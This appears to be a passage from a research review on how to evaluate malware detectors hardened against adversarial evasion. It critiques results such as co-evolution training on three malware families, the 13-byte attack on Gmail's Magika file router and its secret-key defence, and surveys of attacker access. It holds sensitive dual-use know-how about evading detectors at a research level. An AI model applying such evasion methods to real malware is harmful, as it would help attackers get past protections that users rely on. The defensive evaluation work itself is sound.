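Researchers often claim only an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. Showing this requires an upper limit on what the best possible attack could gain. A search that finds no evasive file doesn't establish that limit, because a better search might find one. The claim also has to hold for the defender, who may prefer a detector with fewer false alarms once the attacker has given up.

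### A test on three malware families

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues tested the loop on three families of related malware, Mokes, Strab and DCRat. For each family, they took 500 files, half malicious and half benign, set some aside for validation and testing, and trained a random forest on the EMBER features of the rest.

Their attacker was MAB-Malware, a tool by Song and colleagues that treats evasion as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler has to find out by trial which slot machine pays best. Each possible change to a file corresponds to a slot machine, and the tool learns which changes tend to help files evade detection. It applies changes until the file passes or a budget runs out, then removes the unnecessary ones. The method assumes that changes work independently, so it may overlook combinations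 that only work together.

Jurečková and colleagues compared an undefended detector with one retrained once and one retrained repeatedly. They ran MAB-Malware afresh against each version, on test files held out from training. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector, with the number of files in brackets. The last column gives the highest true evasion rate compatible with the final result at 95% confidence.

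| Family | Malicious test files | No defence | One round | Repeated rounds | Upper limit after repeated rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mokes | 48 | 95.83% (46) | 6.25% (3) | 0% (0) | 6.1% |
| Strab | 53 | 77.36% (41) | 45.28% (24) | 1.89% (1) | 8.6% |
| DCRat | 50 | 96% (48) | 90% (45) | 0% (0) | 5.8% |

The file counts are inferred, because Jurečková and colleagues report only percentages. They are the smallest numbers that produce those percentages, and they come to about a fifth of each family's 250 malicious files, a common share for a test set.

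For DCRat, one round of retraining did almost nothing to reduce evasion, but repeated rounds stopped every attack. According to the paper's text, one round slightly increased evasion for this family, but its table shows evasion falling from 96% to 90%.

In successive rounds, the attacks found 130, 139, 5 and 4 new evasive training files for Mokes; 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 for Strab; and 155, 155 and 155 for DCRat. The loop stopped when they found no more. For DCRat, the count fell from 155 to zero in one round. For Strab, it fell to 25 and then rose to 99, so a defender who had stopped at the first sharp drop would have missed most of the weaknesses found in round four.

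### Does this amount to near-total immunity?

Jurečková and colleagues conclude that the training loop gives near-total immunity. For Strab and DCRat, the improvement over one round is far too large to be chance. For Mokes, the improvement consists of three files that evaded the detector trained for one round but not the one trained for repeated rounds. If the two detectors were equally good and gave different results on three files, all three differences would favour the repeatedly trained detector one time in eight.

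A rate of zero is also uncertain in a test this small. If 6% of altered Mokes files could evade the final detector, a sample of 48 would contain no evasive files about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes the files are independent, but files within a family are often near copies of each other, which makes the evidence even weaker.

The Mokes result after one round is hard to reconcile with the training record. Only 3 of 48 test files (6.25%) evaded the one-round detector, yet during the loop an attack on a one-round detector produced at least 130 evasive files from at most about 200 malicious training files. Separate training runs or different attack settings could explain the difference, but either would mean that 6.25% is not a stable estimate.

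Jurečková and colleagues also report that the loop raised the average number of queries for a successful evasion of the Strab detector from 31 to 3,118. This average appears to rest on one file, because only one of the 53 files evaded the final detector. The average for Mokes after one round, 932.33, is consistent with three files. These few files took many queries, but they are too few to establish how many a successful evasion typically takes.

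The final Strab detector also had a recall of 0.98 on unaltered malware, so it missed one of the 53 files without any attack. The file that needed 3,118 queries must be a different one, since the detector flagged it at first. At least two of the 53 files (3.8%) could therefore get past the detector. The recall figures for attacked files can't replace this count because they mix altered and unaltered malware. For example, the undefended DCRat detector has a recall of 0.49 on such a mix, although 96% of the files evaded it.

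The choice of families and features limits the result further. Jurečková and colleagues picked these families because MAB-Malware had done well on them against the EMBER classifier, so the selection partly explains the high evasion rates without a defence. Košťál and Jureček found the EMBER classifier much easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial products. It is also easier for a detector to separate one family from benign files than to recognise malware in general.

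The most important limitation is that the same tool supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks, so the result applies only to MAB-Malware's attacks on these detectors. Jurečková and colleagues call their attacker a worst case because it has full access to the detector, but MAB-Malware is a black-box method that learns from queries and doesn't use the forest's decision trees. An attacker who read the trees could look for combinations of changes that the tool never tries.

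*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that better searches exist. It adapts MAB-Malware's strategy to Android apps and compares it with its own attack, also called REPLICANT, which uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to decide what to change and when to query the detector. Both attacks could make the same changes and had 20 queries per file. Against random forests, MAB-Malware's strategy succeeded with 76.2% of the malware that every detector in the comparison had caught before alteration, and REPLICANT succeeded with 93.3%. The gap may differ in size for the Strab attack, which ran for thousands of queries, but a detector that stops the weaker search will not necessarily stop the stronger one.

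### How much the simulated attacker can adapt

In the loop by Jurečková and colleagues, the attacker reruns one tool against each new detector. In the min-max system by Ebrahimi and colleagues, the attacker also improves its policy between rounds through reinforcement learning. This lets it develop new sequences of changes as the detector improves, if it trains long enough to find them.

NashAE gives the attacker a narrower choice. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries*, built it to recognise encrypted network traffic from malware. It combines four classifiers, and the defender chooses the weight e<sub>j</sub> of each one. The attacker has several methods for altering traffic and chooses how much to use each, a<sub>i</sub>. If E<sub>i</sub>(e) is the evasion rate of method i against the combined detector, the game is

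min<sub>e</sub> max<sub>a</sub> Σ a<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>(e).

Zhuang and colleagues search for good attack weights, then for good detector weights, and repeat. They use Bayesian optimisation, which selects the next weights to try based on the results of earlier trials.

If the attack weights are shares that add up to 1, the formula shows why alternating exact best responses could fail to converge. For a given detector, the attacker's sum is highest when all the weight is on the most successful method. The defender would then adjust to that method, and the attacker would switch to another. A mixture of methods is a best response only if they are all equally successful, so the loop has to reach detector weights that make them equally successful.

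The experiments used two black-box attackers, which developed their attacks on a substitute model. One used a fixed, even mixture of methods, and the other adapted the mixture to the detector. On the CTU13 data set, NashAE and two earlier defences, Omni and NashRL, each caught more than 80% of the traffic altered by the fixed attacker. Against the adaptive attacker, Omni's detection rate fell to 22%, while NashAE and NashRL still caught around 80%. On a second data set, NashAE caught over 75% and NashRL less than 60%.

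Roughly a fifth to a quarter of the altered traffic therefore still evaded NashAE. The headline gain of 58% over advanced methods seems to be the difference from Omni. On CTU13, NashRL was only 2.5% behind NashAE. Zhuang and colleagues altered feature vectors under rules meant to keep the traffic valid, such as leaving the victim's packets unchanged. They acknowledge that altering the traffic itself would be a more realistic test. The adaptive attacker could only reweight known attack methods, so the results are weak evidence of how NashAE would perform against a new one.

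### Attacks that were not part of the training

McFadden and colleagues tested whether hardening a detector against one attack protects it from another. They hardened seven Android detectors for 15 rounds, either against REPLICANT or against the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which adds whichever piece of benign code lowers the detector's score most. They then attacked every detector with both attacks. All attackers had white-box access. The table shows the evasion rates.

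| Detectors | Attack used for hardening | Evasion by REPLICANT | Evasion by the greedy attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all seven | REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Average of all seven | Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| Random forest | REPLICANT | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Random forest | Greedy attack | 77.4% | 7.8% |

An evaluator who hardened the random forest against the greedy attack and tested it only with that attack would report an evasion rate of 7.8%. The other attack, using the same set of possible changes, has an evasion rate of 77.4% against the same forest. Jurečková and colleagues also used random forests, but to classify Windows files.

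Hardening against REPLICANT protected most of the detectors from both attacks. One exception was HCC, a neural network, which the greedy attack still evaded 51.2% of the time. McFadden and colleagues attribute the better protection to the variety of the evasive files, which they collected throughout REPLICANT's training, including from its early, clumsy attempts. The greedy attack, by contrast, keeps reusing a small set of changes. But REPLICANT is also the stronger attack, and the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of strength.

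The protection largely disappeared when the attacker gained new kinds of change. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using half of the available code fragments. REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the fragments. A claim of robustness against "unseen attacks" is therefore ambiguous. The attacker may search the same changes in a new way, which these detectors resisted fairly well, or may use changes that the defender never trained on, which they resisted poorly.

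These rates come from the recorded effect of each code fragment on the features, not from building and running every altered app. The experiments are otherwise much more extensive than the Windows tests, with ten repetitions for each of two training periods.

### When the attacker finds nothing new

The training loop can stop either because the detector has become strong or because the attacker is too weak. McFadden and colleagues compared a fixed amount of attacker training per round with a schedule that doubled it every five rounds. The table shows how many new evasive examples each schedule produced.

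| Round | Fixed training | Doubled every five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15,776 | 16,209 |
| 5 | 1,930 | 1,717 |
| 10 | 134 | 541 |
| 11 | 88 | 3,444 |
| 15 | 82 | 221 |

When the amount of training was fixed, the attacker seemed to be running out of new attacks by round 11. An attacker with more training found 3,444 new examples in that round, even though the detector it faced had already been trained on more altered malware. To check for a weak attacker, the evaluator should therefore increase its training budget after the loop appears to have finished. The evaluator should also train a new attacker from scratch against the final detector, try a different search method, and hold back some kinds of changes to the malware for the final test.

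The attacker also has to know about every part of the defence. PAD-SMA, one of the Android defences that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested, adds a second model to detect signs of tampering. When they attacked only the main classifier, 3.32% of examples got past both models, compared with 94.56% when they also accounted for the second model.

### Cycling and forgetting

A detector can keep changing without becoming harder to evade, like the second defender in the example with three disguises. The latest round's evasion rate isn't enough to detect this cycling. To check for it, the evaluator can save the detector and the altered files from every round, then test each detector on each set of files. If later detectors miss files that earlier ones caught, old weaknesses have returned. The rise from 25 to 99 evasive Strab files could be due to cycling or to a newly discovered weakness, and this test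 would distinguish the two. Requiring several rounds without new evasions is also safer than stopping after one.

Forgetting can also begin after the loop has finished, because vendors keep updating their detectors with recent files that may include no altered malware. McFadden and colleagues measured this effect over three years, using attackers trained before the updates began.

| Detector | Average white-box evasion rate |
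| --- | --- |
| Hardened, then left unchanged | 0.1% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly without altered malware | 19.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly with altered malware | 0.6% |

Monthly updates undid part of the hardening unless each one included a new round of attacks. A vendor can check for this by keeping an archive of altered files and testing every update on it. This test shows whether old protection has survived, but not whether the detector can resist a new attack. The rates in this table are low partly because the attackers did not adapt to the hardened detectors. When REPLICANT could train against the hardened detectors, it evaded them 9.9% of the time on average.

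### More false alarms

Retraining adds many examples labelled as malware and usually none labelled as benign. By the end of the DCRat loop, the training data contained 465 altered files as well as the original malware. If there were about 155 malicious and 155 benign files at the start, the malicious share rose from half to four-fifths. A detector trained on this mix may catch more altered malware partly because it has become more likely to label any file as malware.

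The hardened Android detectors that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested raised two to three times as many false alarms as the undefended network. McFadden and colleagues also report that hardened detectors performed worse on ordinary files. The detectors' average F<sub>1</sub> score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month after hardening against REPLICANT. SecSVM's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years the average F<sub>1</sub> score rose from 26.7 to 29.5, so the altered examples may also have helped with later malware.

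Jurečková and colleagues found no such drawback, and their Strab detector even became more accurate on unaltered files. Its precision and accuracy imply about four false alarms among 47 benign files before the loop and one afterwards. A test this small can't show whether the false positive rate is acceptable, because even a detector with no false alarms among 50 benign files could have a true rate of almost 6%.

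To check whether robustness comes from flagging more files overall, the evaluator should reset the threshold after each round, using a separate set of benign files, so that every detector has the same false positive rate. The comparison then shows whether the new detector catches more altered malware at that rate.

If all the altered training files come from one tool, the detector may learn to recognise traces of the tool instead of malicious behaviour. The evaluator should test for this separately by applying the same changes to benign files and counting how many the detector flags. If the count is high, the detector would probably also flag legitimate software that undergoes similar processing, such as programs whose developers compress or disguise their code to prevent copying.

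## Comparing the model with deployed systems and real attackers

A hardened detector is usually only one part of a product. An email service, for example, may check an attachment against known signatures, identify its file type and then pass it to a scanner for that type. The evasion rate of any one part can be much higher or lower than that of the whole service.

Suppose the signature check misses half of all malicious attachments. A model called a router then identifies each remaining file's type and chooses a scanner. The right scanner misses 5% of malware, and a wrong one misses 95%. The router normally picks a wrong scanner for 3% of files, but an attacker can alter files so that it does so for 90%. If the router picks wrongly for a share m of files, the share of malware that reaches users is

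0.5 × [0.95m + 0.05(1 − m)].

| What the evaluator tests | Attacker's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| The right scanner alone | 5% |
| The router alone, under attack | 90% |
| The whole service, with no attack on the router | 3.9% |
| The whole service, with the router under attack | 43% |
| The same, if fixed rules choose the right scanner for four files in five | 10.6% |

Testing the scanner alone would greatly overstate the service's security, and testing the router alone would greatly understate it. An attacker who starts with malware that the signature check already misses doubles all three figures for the whole service.

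*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a real system of this kind, Facebook's spam detector. Each of its four layers combines machine learning with other methods. The upper layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, helps most in the last layer, but few events get that far. An evaluator who attacked only the last layer's neural network would be testing it on messages that the earlier layers might have stopped.

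Facebook's final decision draws on several layers and is not immediate. A spammer may therefore not know which layer acted, or even that a machine learning model was involved. Assuming that such an attacker has even binary black-box access would be generous.

### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's file router

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail routes attachments to malware scanners in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the tools that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Google reported that Magika identified file types better than the earlier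 rules and let specialised document scanners check 11% more files. Its developers said when they released it that they had not designed it to resist attacks.

Google had published Magika with its weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Nasr and colleagues sent samples through Gmail to check that Gmail's version behaved like the published one, and the two had the same weights. An attacker could therefore get white-box access to this part of Gmail by downloading the published model.

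The researchers used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. When they could change any byte, five changes were enough to mislead Magika in 90% of cases. Many such changes would stop the file from opening, so they repeated the test on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents, and altered only bytes that the format leaves free. Thirteen changes then misled Magika in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of changes the attack always succeeded. Thirteen bytes are about 0.8% of what Magika reads, a much larger share than they are of a file of several megabytes.

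The 90% is the share of files that were misidentified. Nasr and colleagues say they used the same 1,130 files throughout, which would mean about 70 files across the seven formats. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be between about 81% and 95%. The files came from Magika's general test set, not from a malware collection. The researchers confirmed malicious behaviour only for the files in their end-to-end test, although changes to free bytes should not affect how a file behaves.

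In the end-to-end test, an altered malicious PDF passed through Gmail to another account that the researchers controlled. They had Google's permission and sent nothing to other users. This proof of concept used a file that existing antivirus scanners did not recognise. The researchers had to make the outcome depend on the router, Magika, because Gmail's other rules would normally have blocked some dangerous files and sent others to the right scanner regardless of Magika's output. The test conditions could also have made a recipient less likely to open the file. The test shows that a mistake by the router can defeat the whole system, but it does not measure how often malware would evade Gmail.

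### Why a retrained copy stayed vulnerable

One remedy was for Google to run a different, private version of Magika in Gmail while keeping the published one available. Nasr and colleagues tested this against an attacker who has the published design and training code and can collect similar data, but lacks the private weights. This attacker can still train substitute models for a transfer attack.

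The simplest version of this defence was to retrain the model from a different random starting point. An attacker with one substitute succeeded 35% of the time by changing 10 bytes, far less often than with the real weights. But the attacker can train several substitutes and look for a change that fools all of them. Such a change tends to exploit weaknesses that the models share, because one that relies on a peculiarity of a single model would not fool the others. As the number of substitutes grew, the success rate of these attacks approached that of attacks on the target itself.

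Simple randomisation failed because all the models had learned the same task from similar data, so they shared the same weaknesses despite having different weights. Varying the network's design as well as its weights made transfer attacks harder, but an attacker could respond by training substitutes with a range of designs.

The researchers also tried hiding which bytes the private model reads. They shifted the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes, which greatly reduced the success of an attack built on one substitute. However, when the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes on many of the possible positions, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who could send test files to the private model needed less computation, because the model's outputs helped narrow down the hidden positions.

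To test adversarial training, Nasr and colleagues trained private models on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. The models resisted attacks of the size they had trained on, but attacks that changed more bytes soon succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when training used up to 10 altered bytes, and to below 90% with 15. Even the fall to 97% triples the number of errors, and Gmail handles an enormous number of attachments. An attacker can also train the substitute models in the same way and attack those.

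In a final unsuccessful attempt, the researchers adjusted the public model instead of the private one, so that the changes most likely to fool it would differ from those most likely to fool the private model. This barely affected the public model's accuracy and made attacks built on that model alone less effective. But an attacker who knew the method could produce more models with the same adjustment, which raised the attacks' success rate again.

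### A secret key in front of the model

The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method that works on 16-byte blocks. Magika's 1,536 bytes make 96 blocks. AES encrypts each block in a series of rounds that substitute and mix bytes, and the result depends on the key.

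Full AES has at least ten rounds, and its output looks random without the key, so a model trained on it would have almost nothing to learn from. Nasr and colleagues therefore use a single round, which leaves enough of the original patterns for the private model to recognise file types. In a standard round, changing one byte of a block changes four bytes of the output, and the key affects how those four bytes change. If an attacker trains a substitute with another key, the same change to a file therefore alters the substitute's input differently. Hidden positions gave the attacker a limited number of possibilities to cover, but there are far too many possible keys to cover them all.

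| Attacker's position | Bytes changed | Success in misleading the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the weights, may change any byte | 5 | 90% |
| Has the weights, must preserve the file format | 13 | 90% |
| Has one substitute, target retrained with a different random start | 10 | 35% |
| Has 512 substitutes, target protected by a secret key | 50 | 20% |

The 512 substitutes in the last row each had their own key and random start. Some of the remaining 20% may be ordinary classification errors rather than successful transfers, because altering many bytes at random can also cause the model to misclassify a file. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file and reduces accuracy only slightly.

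Protection of this kind depends on the attacker's access. An attacker who obtained the private weights and the key could still succeed, as could one able to send the private model many queries. Nasr and colleagues claim only that the public version no longer gives an attacker an advantage. The 50-byte limit is not a natural one, because byte counts are a poor measure of an attacker's effort and most common formats have room for much larger changes.

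The key does give the defender a secret they can replace after a leak, which detectors normally lack. Replacing it means training a new model, because the old one was trained on bytes scrambled with the old key.

The case shows that anyone who evaluates a product should find out whether any part of it is public, even if the complete product is not. It doesn't show that companies should keep such models secret. Publishing Magika made the attack easy, but it also let outside researchers find the weakness and test remedies.

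### What attackers have been seen to do

Researchers carried out the Magika attack. An attacker with full access to a model can use gradients to find which small changes would move its score fastest, but Nasr and colleagues say there are very few cases in which real adversaries have used them to cause harm. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found none.

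They then obtained data from a security company whose product uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to examine by hand. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among a small selection of the others, the researchers found evasive tricks that had been familiar for decades, but no sign that anyone had used gradients.

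This is good evidence that simple methods still work against deployed detectors, so an evaluation that includes only sophisticated attacks could miss the ones that occur every day. The same finding is much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks do not happen, because the sample contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain. An attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless would not have appeared in the sample, and a capable attacker would be aiming for that result.

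Undetected attacks leave no record, and even a detected one may not reveal its method, because an attacker could produce the same altered page by calculation or by trial and error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of only 100 evasive pages. Even if these were a random selection and none involved gradients, the true share of evasive pages made using gradients could still be as high as 3%. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, though no one can yet prove it.

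Later papers can make the evidence look broader than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it doesn't provide an independent search. It adds that outsiders cannot access a deployed intrusion detector's gradients and that such systems are not built to answer outsiders' queries. These are good reasons to expect few gradient-based attacks, but the Magika case shows that the point about access does not hold for every product.

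### People as part of the cost

The choice between a simple and a sophisticated attack depends partly on how much skilled work each takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the 2021 MLSEC anti-phishing challenge, in which participants had to evade a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field and did not use machine learning to search for changes.

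The winners were also the last to submit their solution, while the third-placed team was the first. Ranking teams by queries leaves out speed, which attackers also care about, and a criminal in a hurry might have preferred the third-placed team. The submission dates don't show how many hours each team worked, so we can't use the contest to estimate how much work an attack takes.

Research papers rarely measure this human work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences held between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them, 78 of which considered only deep learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, but they counted only expenses. None measured the human effort. Papers about attacks generally counted queries, while papers about defences measured lost performance.

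The same review found that papers use the usual terms for an attacker's knowledge in incompatible ways. In one paper, a "black-box" attacker has no data with which to build a substitute model, while in another the attacker already has models trained for the same task. This alone could make the two papers' results differ widely, so an evaluator must state what the attacker has rather than rely on the term.

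Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the view that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than finding a single deceptive example. For malware, this means that the cost of making one evasive file in a laboratory is a poor guide to the cost of a campaign, because once several victims have reported files with the same distinctive change, a vendor can write a signature for it.

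### How much access outsiders have

An evaluator needs to know which kinds of access are possible and how common each one is. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked whether a third party could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or obtain the model, and compared the replies with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including poisoning, evasion and copying a model. All six were possible for at least some of the systems.

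Only 4.1% of participants, or about 11 people, reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as white-box evasion requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. In a further 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but could not see the outputs or access anything else. Attackers in that position have to rely on transfer attacks or general knowledge.

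The number of queries outsiders could make differed sharply from what researchers usually assume. The table compares the replies with 11 black-box evasion attacks from an earlier literature survey, grouped by the fewest queries each attack needed.

| Queries | Participants whose systems allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | Not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
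| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |
| No reply | 19.1% | Not applicable |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Among systems that answer outsiders, about a third allow fewer than 100 queries and another third have no limit. Many systems would therefore stop an attack that needs 500 queries, and many others would allow far more. An evaluator could learn more by testing attacks with fewer than 100 queries and with no limit than by choosing one moderate limit.

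Research also tends to assume that attackers can poison more training data than they probably could in practice. Of 16 poisoning papers in another literature survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of data that participants drew from public sources as a guide to how much an outsider might alter, and fewer than 10.7% of participants had a share in that range.

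These percentages describe AI systems in general. About one in seven participants worked for a cybersecurity company, and the survey doesn't report separate results for malware detectors. An antivirus product that anyone can install allows unlimited queries, even if few other AI systems do. Grosse and colleagues point out that the features malware detectors use are often secret, which limits attackers. But Yang and colleagues used only yes-or-no answers from antivirus products to infer which parts of a file decided the verdicts, so this protection is incomplete.

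The survey also covers only the channels that practitioners are aware of, so the real threat could be greater, according to the paper. For example, a participant who doesn't know that their product includes a publicly available component might report that outsiders cannot obtain the model. Most participants came from Europe and North America, and the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the 4.1% figure should be read as "uncommon" and not as a precise rate.

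Even attackers with access to a deployed system can fail. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies of image classifiers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but that the attacks work less well on commercial cloud services. The paper attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers measure the attacks. In a similar result for malware, GAMMA evaded the EMBER detector far more often than it evaded commercial products.

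### The case against paying for robustness

If sophisticated attacks are rare, a company may have better uses for its money than a model that resists them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies do. They call a model robust if an adversary cannot easily mislead it. Such a model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one and is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

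They compare the two with a simple formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors are equally costly and training is free, the robust model is worth having only if

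z < pA.

If the non-robust model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model's accuracy must be at least 94.05%, a drop of no more than 0.95 percentage points.

Training costs make robustness even harder to justify. If D is the extra cost of training divided by the number of inputs, each error must cost at least D/(pA − z) for robustness to pay. Suppose robust training costs an extra $100,000, and the model will handle a million files before it is replaced but loses half a percentage point of accuracy. D is then 10 cents, and robustness pays only if each error costs more than about $22.

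For many purposes, errors are not equally costly. Raff and colleagues note that an approved loan to a fraudster can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If an error on an attack costs k times as much as any other error, their model gives the break-even condition

p = z / (k(A − z) + z).

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile for Magika depends heavily on k. The training reduced accuracy from 99% to 97%, so z is 0.02. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, attacks would have to make up about 2% of all files to justify the training. If it does 100 times as much harm, about one file in 4,850 is enough. Both thresholds are too low, because the formula assumes that the robust model withstands any attack, while the hardened versions of Magika failed against changes larger than those in their training.

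Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion as "impractical" for an average company, since an attacker with that much knowledge probably has easier options. Their example for malware is packing, a common way of hiding a program's contents that needs no machine learning. They rate evasion with less knowledge as realistic, but cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, while those who knew everything succeeded 100% of the time. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on measurements of how often such attacks occur.

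Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model rather than making the model itself robust. A company can require users to register before submitting anything, add rules that are hard to get around, or retrain often enough that an attack soon stops working. In the preprint of their paper, they discuss a commercial spam filter that outsiders evaded using a copy of it. They consider a special remedy unnecessary because the attack did not affect several other parts of the filtering system.

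They also recommend that companies carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. The sample would include files that the detector confidently passed, so it could help reveal attacks that leave no record. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen files is an attack, the true share of attacks is probably below 0.1%. Ruling out a share as small as one in 4,850 would take about 14,500 checks, and the experts would still find only the attacks they could recognise.

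### What Magika adds to the argument

The Magika case supports part of this reasoning. Adversarial training reduced accuracy and gave limited protection, while changing the processing in front of the model worked best. Researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration, so it does not show how often criminals do the same.

But it also contradicts the idea that white-box access generally requires a serious security failure. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for companies that have already suffered a data theft and for models that run on customers' machines, where an attacker can take the software apart. One of their examples is an antivirus product whose installed copy revealed enough for outsiders to make malware look benign. In that case, they consider robust machine learning one of the few possible remedies. Gmail met neither condition, since its scanners ran on Google's servers. The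 exception should therefore cover any company that uses a publicly downloadable model.

Magika also weakens the argument from low success rates, because a low rate may only mean that the attacker in the experiment made little effort. An attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time, close to the 33% that Raff and colleagues cite. With more substitutes, the rate rose towards that of an attacker with full knowledge.

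The argument about other layers depends on how the layers work together. If several detectors examine every file and any of them can block it, an attack on one leaves the others able to block the file. But if a router decides which detector examines each file, an attack on the router can keep a malicious file away from a detector that would have caught it. A company that uses a router should protect it or have more than one detector examine uncertain files.

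Raff and colleagues still see some need for robustness. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest way in as companies improve the rest of their security, and they advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to prepare now. They disagree with researchers who favour robust models mainly about how likely an attack is and what it would cost the attacker, and both can change quickly.

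### If AI agents take over the work

Raff and colleagues say much of the concern about attacks on models comes from the possibility of automating the search for weaknesses. AI agents, which can write and test software with little supervision, could also automate the engineering around that search. The contest and the phishing data that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed date from 2021 and 2022, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues dates from 2023. None of these studies timed attackers with and without agents, so they cannot show how much the effort of altering malware has fallen. A simple calculation can show which conclusions would depend on the size of that fall.

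Suppose a tool for altering malware costs F to build. Each altered file then costs another c, succeeds with probability s and earns g if it does. The attacker breaks even after

F/(sg − c)

files. With invented figures of $20,000 for the tool, $5 per file, a 40% success rate and $50 per success, the attacker needs about 1,330 files. If agents cut both labour costs by 90%, about 103 files are enough. A tool that only a large criminal group could justify would then pay for a much smaller one.

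Cheaper labour would also change the defender's calculations in game-theoretic models. In the earlier example with two types of attacker, the assumed costs gave a 30% chance that an attacker would adapt, and the defender let the borderline file through. If all costs halved, the chance would rise to 60%, and the defender should flag the file. In a Stackelberg prediction game, cheaper labour can be represented by a lower penalty on the attacker's changes.

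Some obstacles to attackers would stay much the same. An agent can write a test file quickly, but a mail provider can still block the account that sends it, and a secret key remains secret. Query limits would matter more relative to labour, especially for detectors that run only on a server. For a product that attackers can install and test in private, labour may be the largest remaining obstacle, so cheaper labour would remove more of the protection.

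Cheaper labour may not make attackers switch to gradient-based attacks, because agents could also reduce the cost of their existing methods. Agents could also help defenders with work such as sorting through thousands of uncertain phishing pages. To find out which side gains more, researchers could have comparable teams attack the same layered system, let only some of them use agents, and record working hours and expenses for each file that gets through and still runs. An evaluator without such data can test a detector using the current estimate of labour costs, then repeat the test using a tenth of that estimate.

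## Calculating and reporting an evasion rate

An evaluator can truthfully report any of several evasion rates from one experiment. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files before alteration. After alteration, 360 of the 900 evade the detector, and 270 of those still work. Of the 270, 180 needed at most 100 queries, and 90 of those 180 also evade a second, behavioural layer.

| Reported rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
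| --- | --- | --- |
| 46% | (100 + 360)/1,000 | What share of all the files does the detector miss once the attack is over? |
| 40% | 360/900 | How often does the attack turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one? |
| 30% | 270/900 | How often does it do so with a file that still works? |
| 20% | 180/900 | How often does it do so within 100 queries? |
| 10% | 90/900 | How often does it do so within 100 queries and also get past the second layer? |

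The arithmetic is right in every row, but 100 of the 460 evasions behind the 46% were not caused by the attack. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* uses a sixth method, dividing the number of successful alterations by all files submitted, which would give 36% here.

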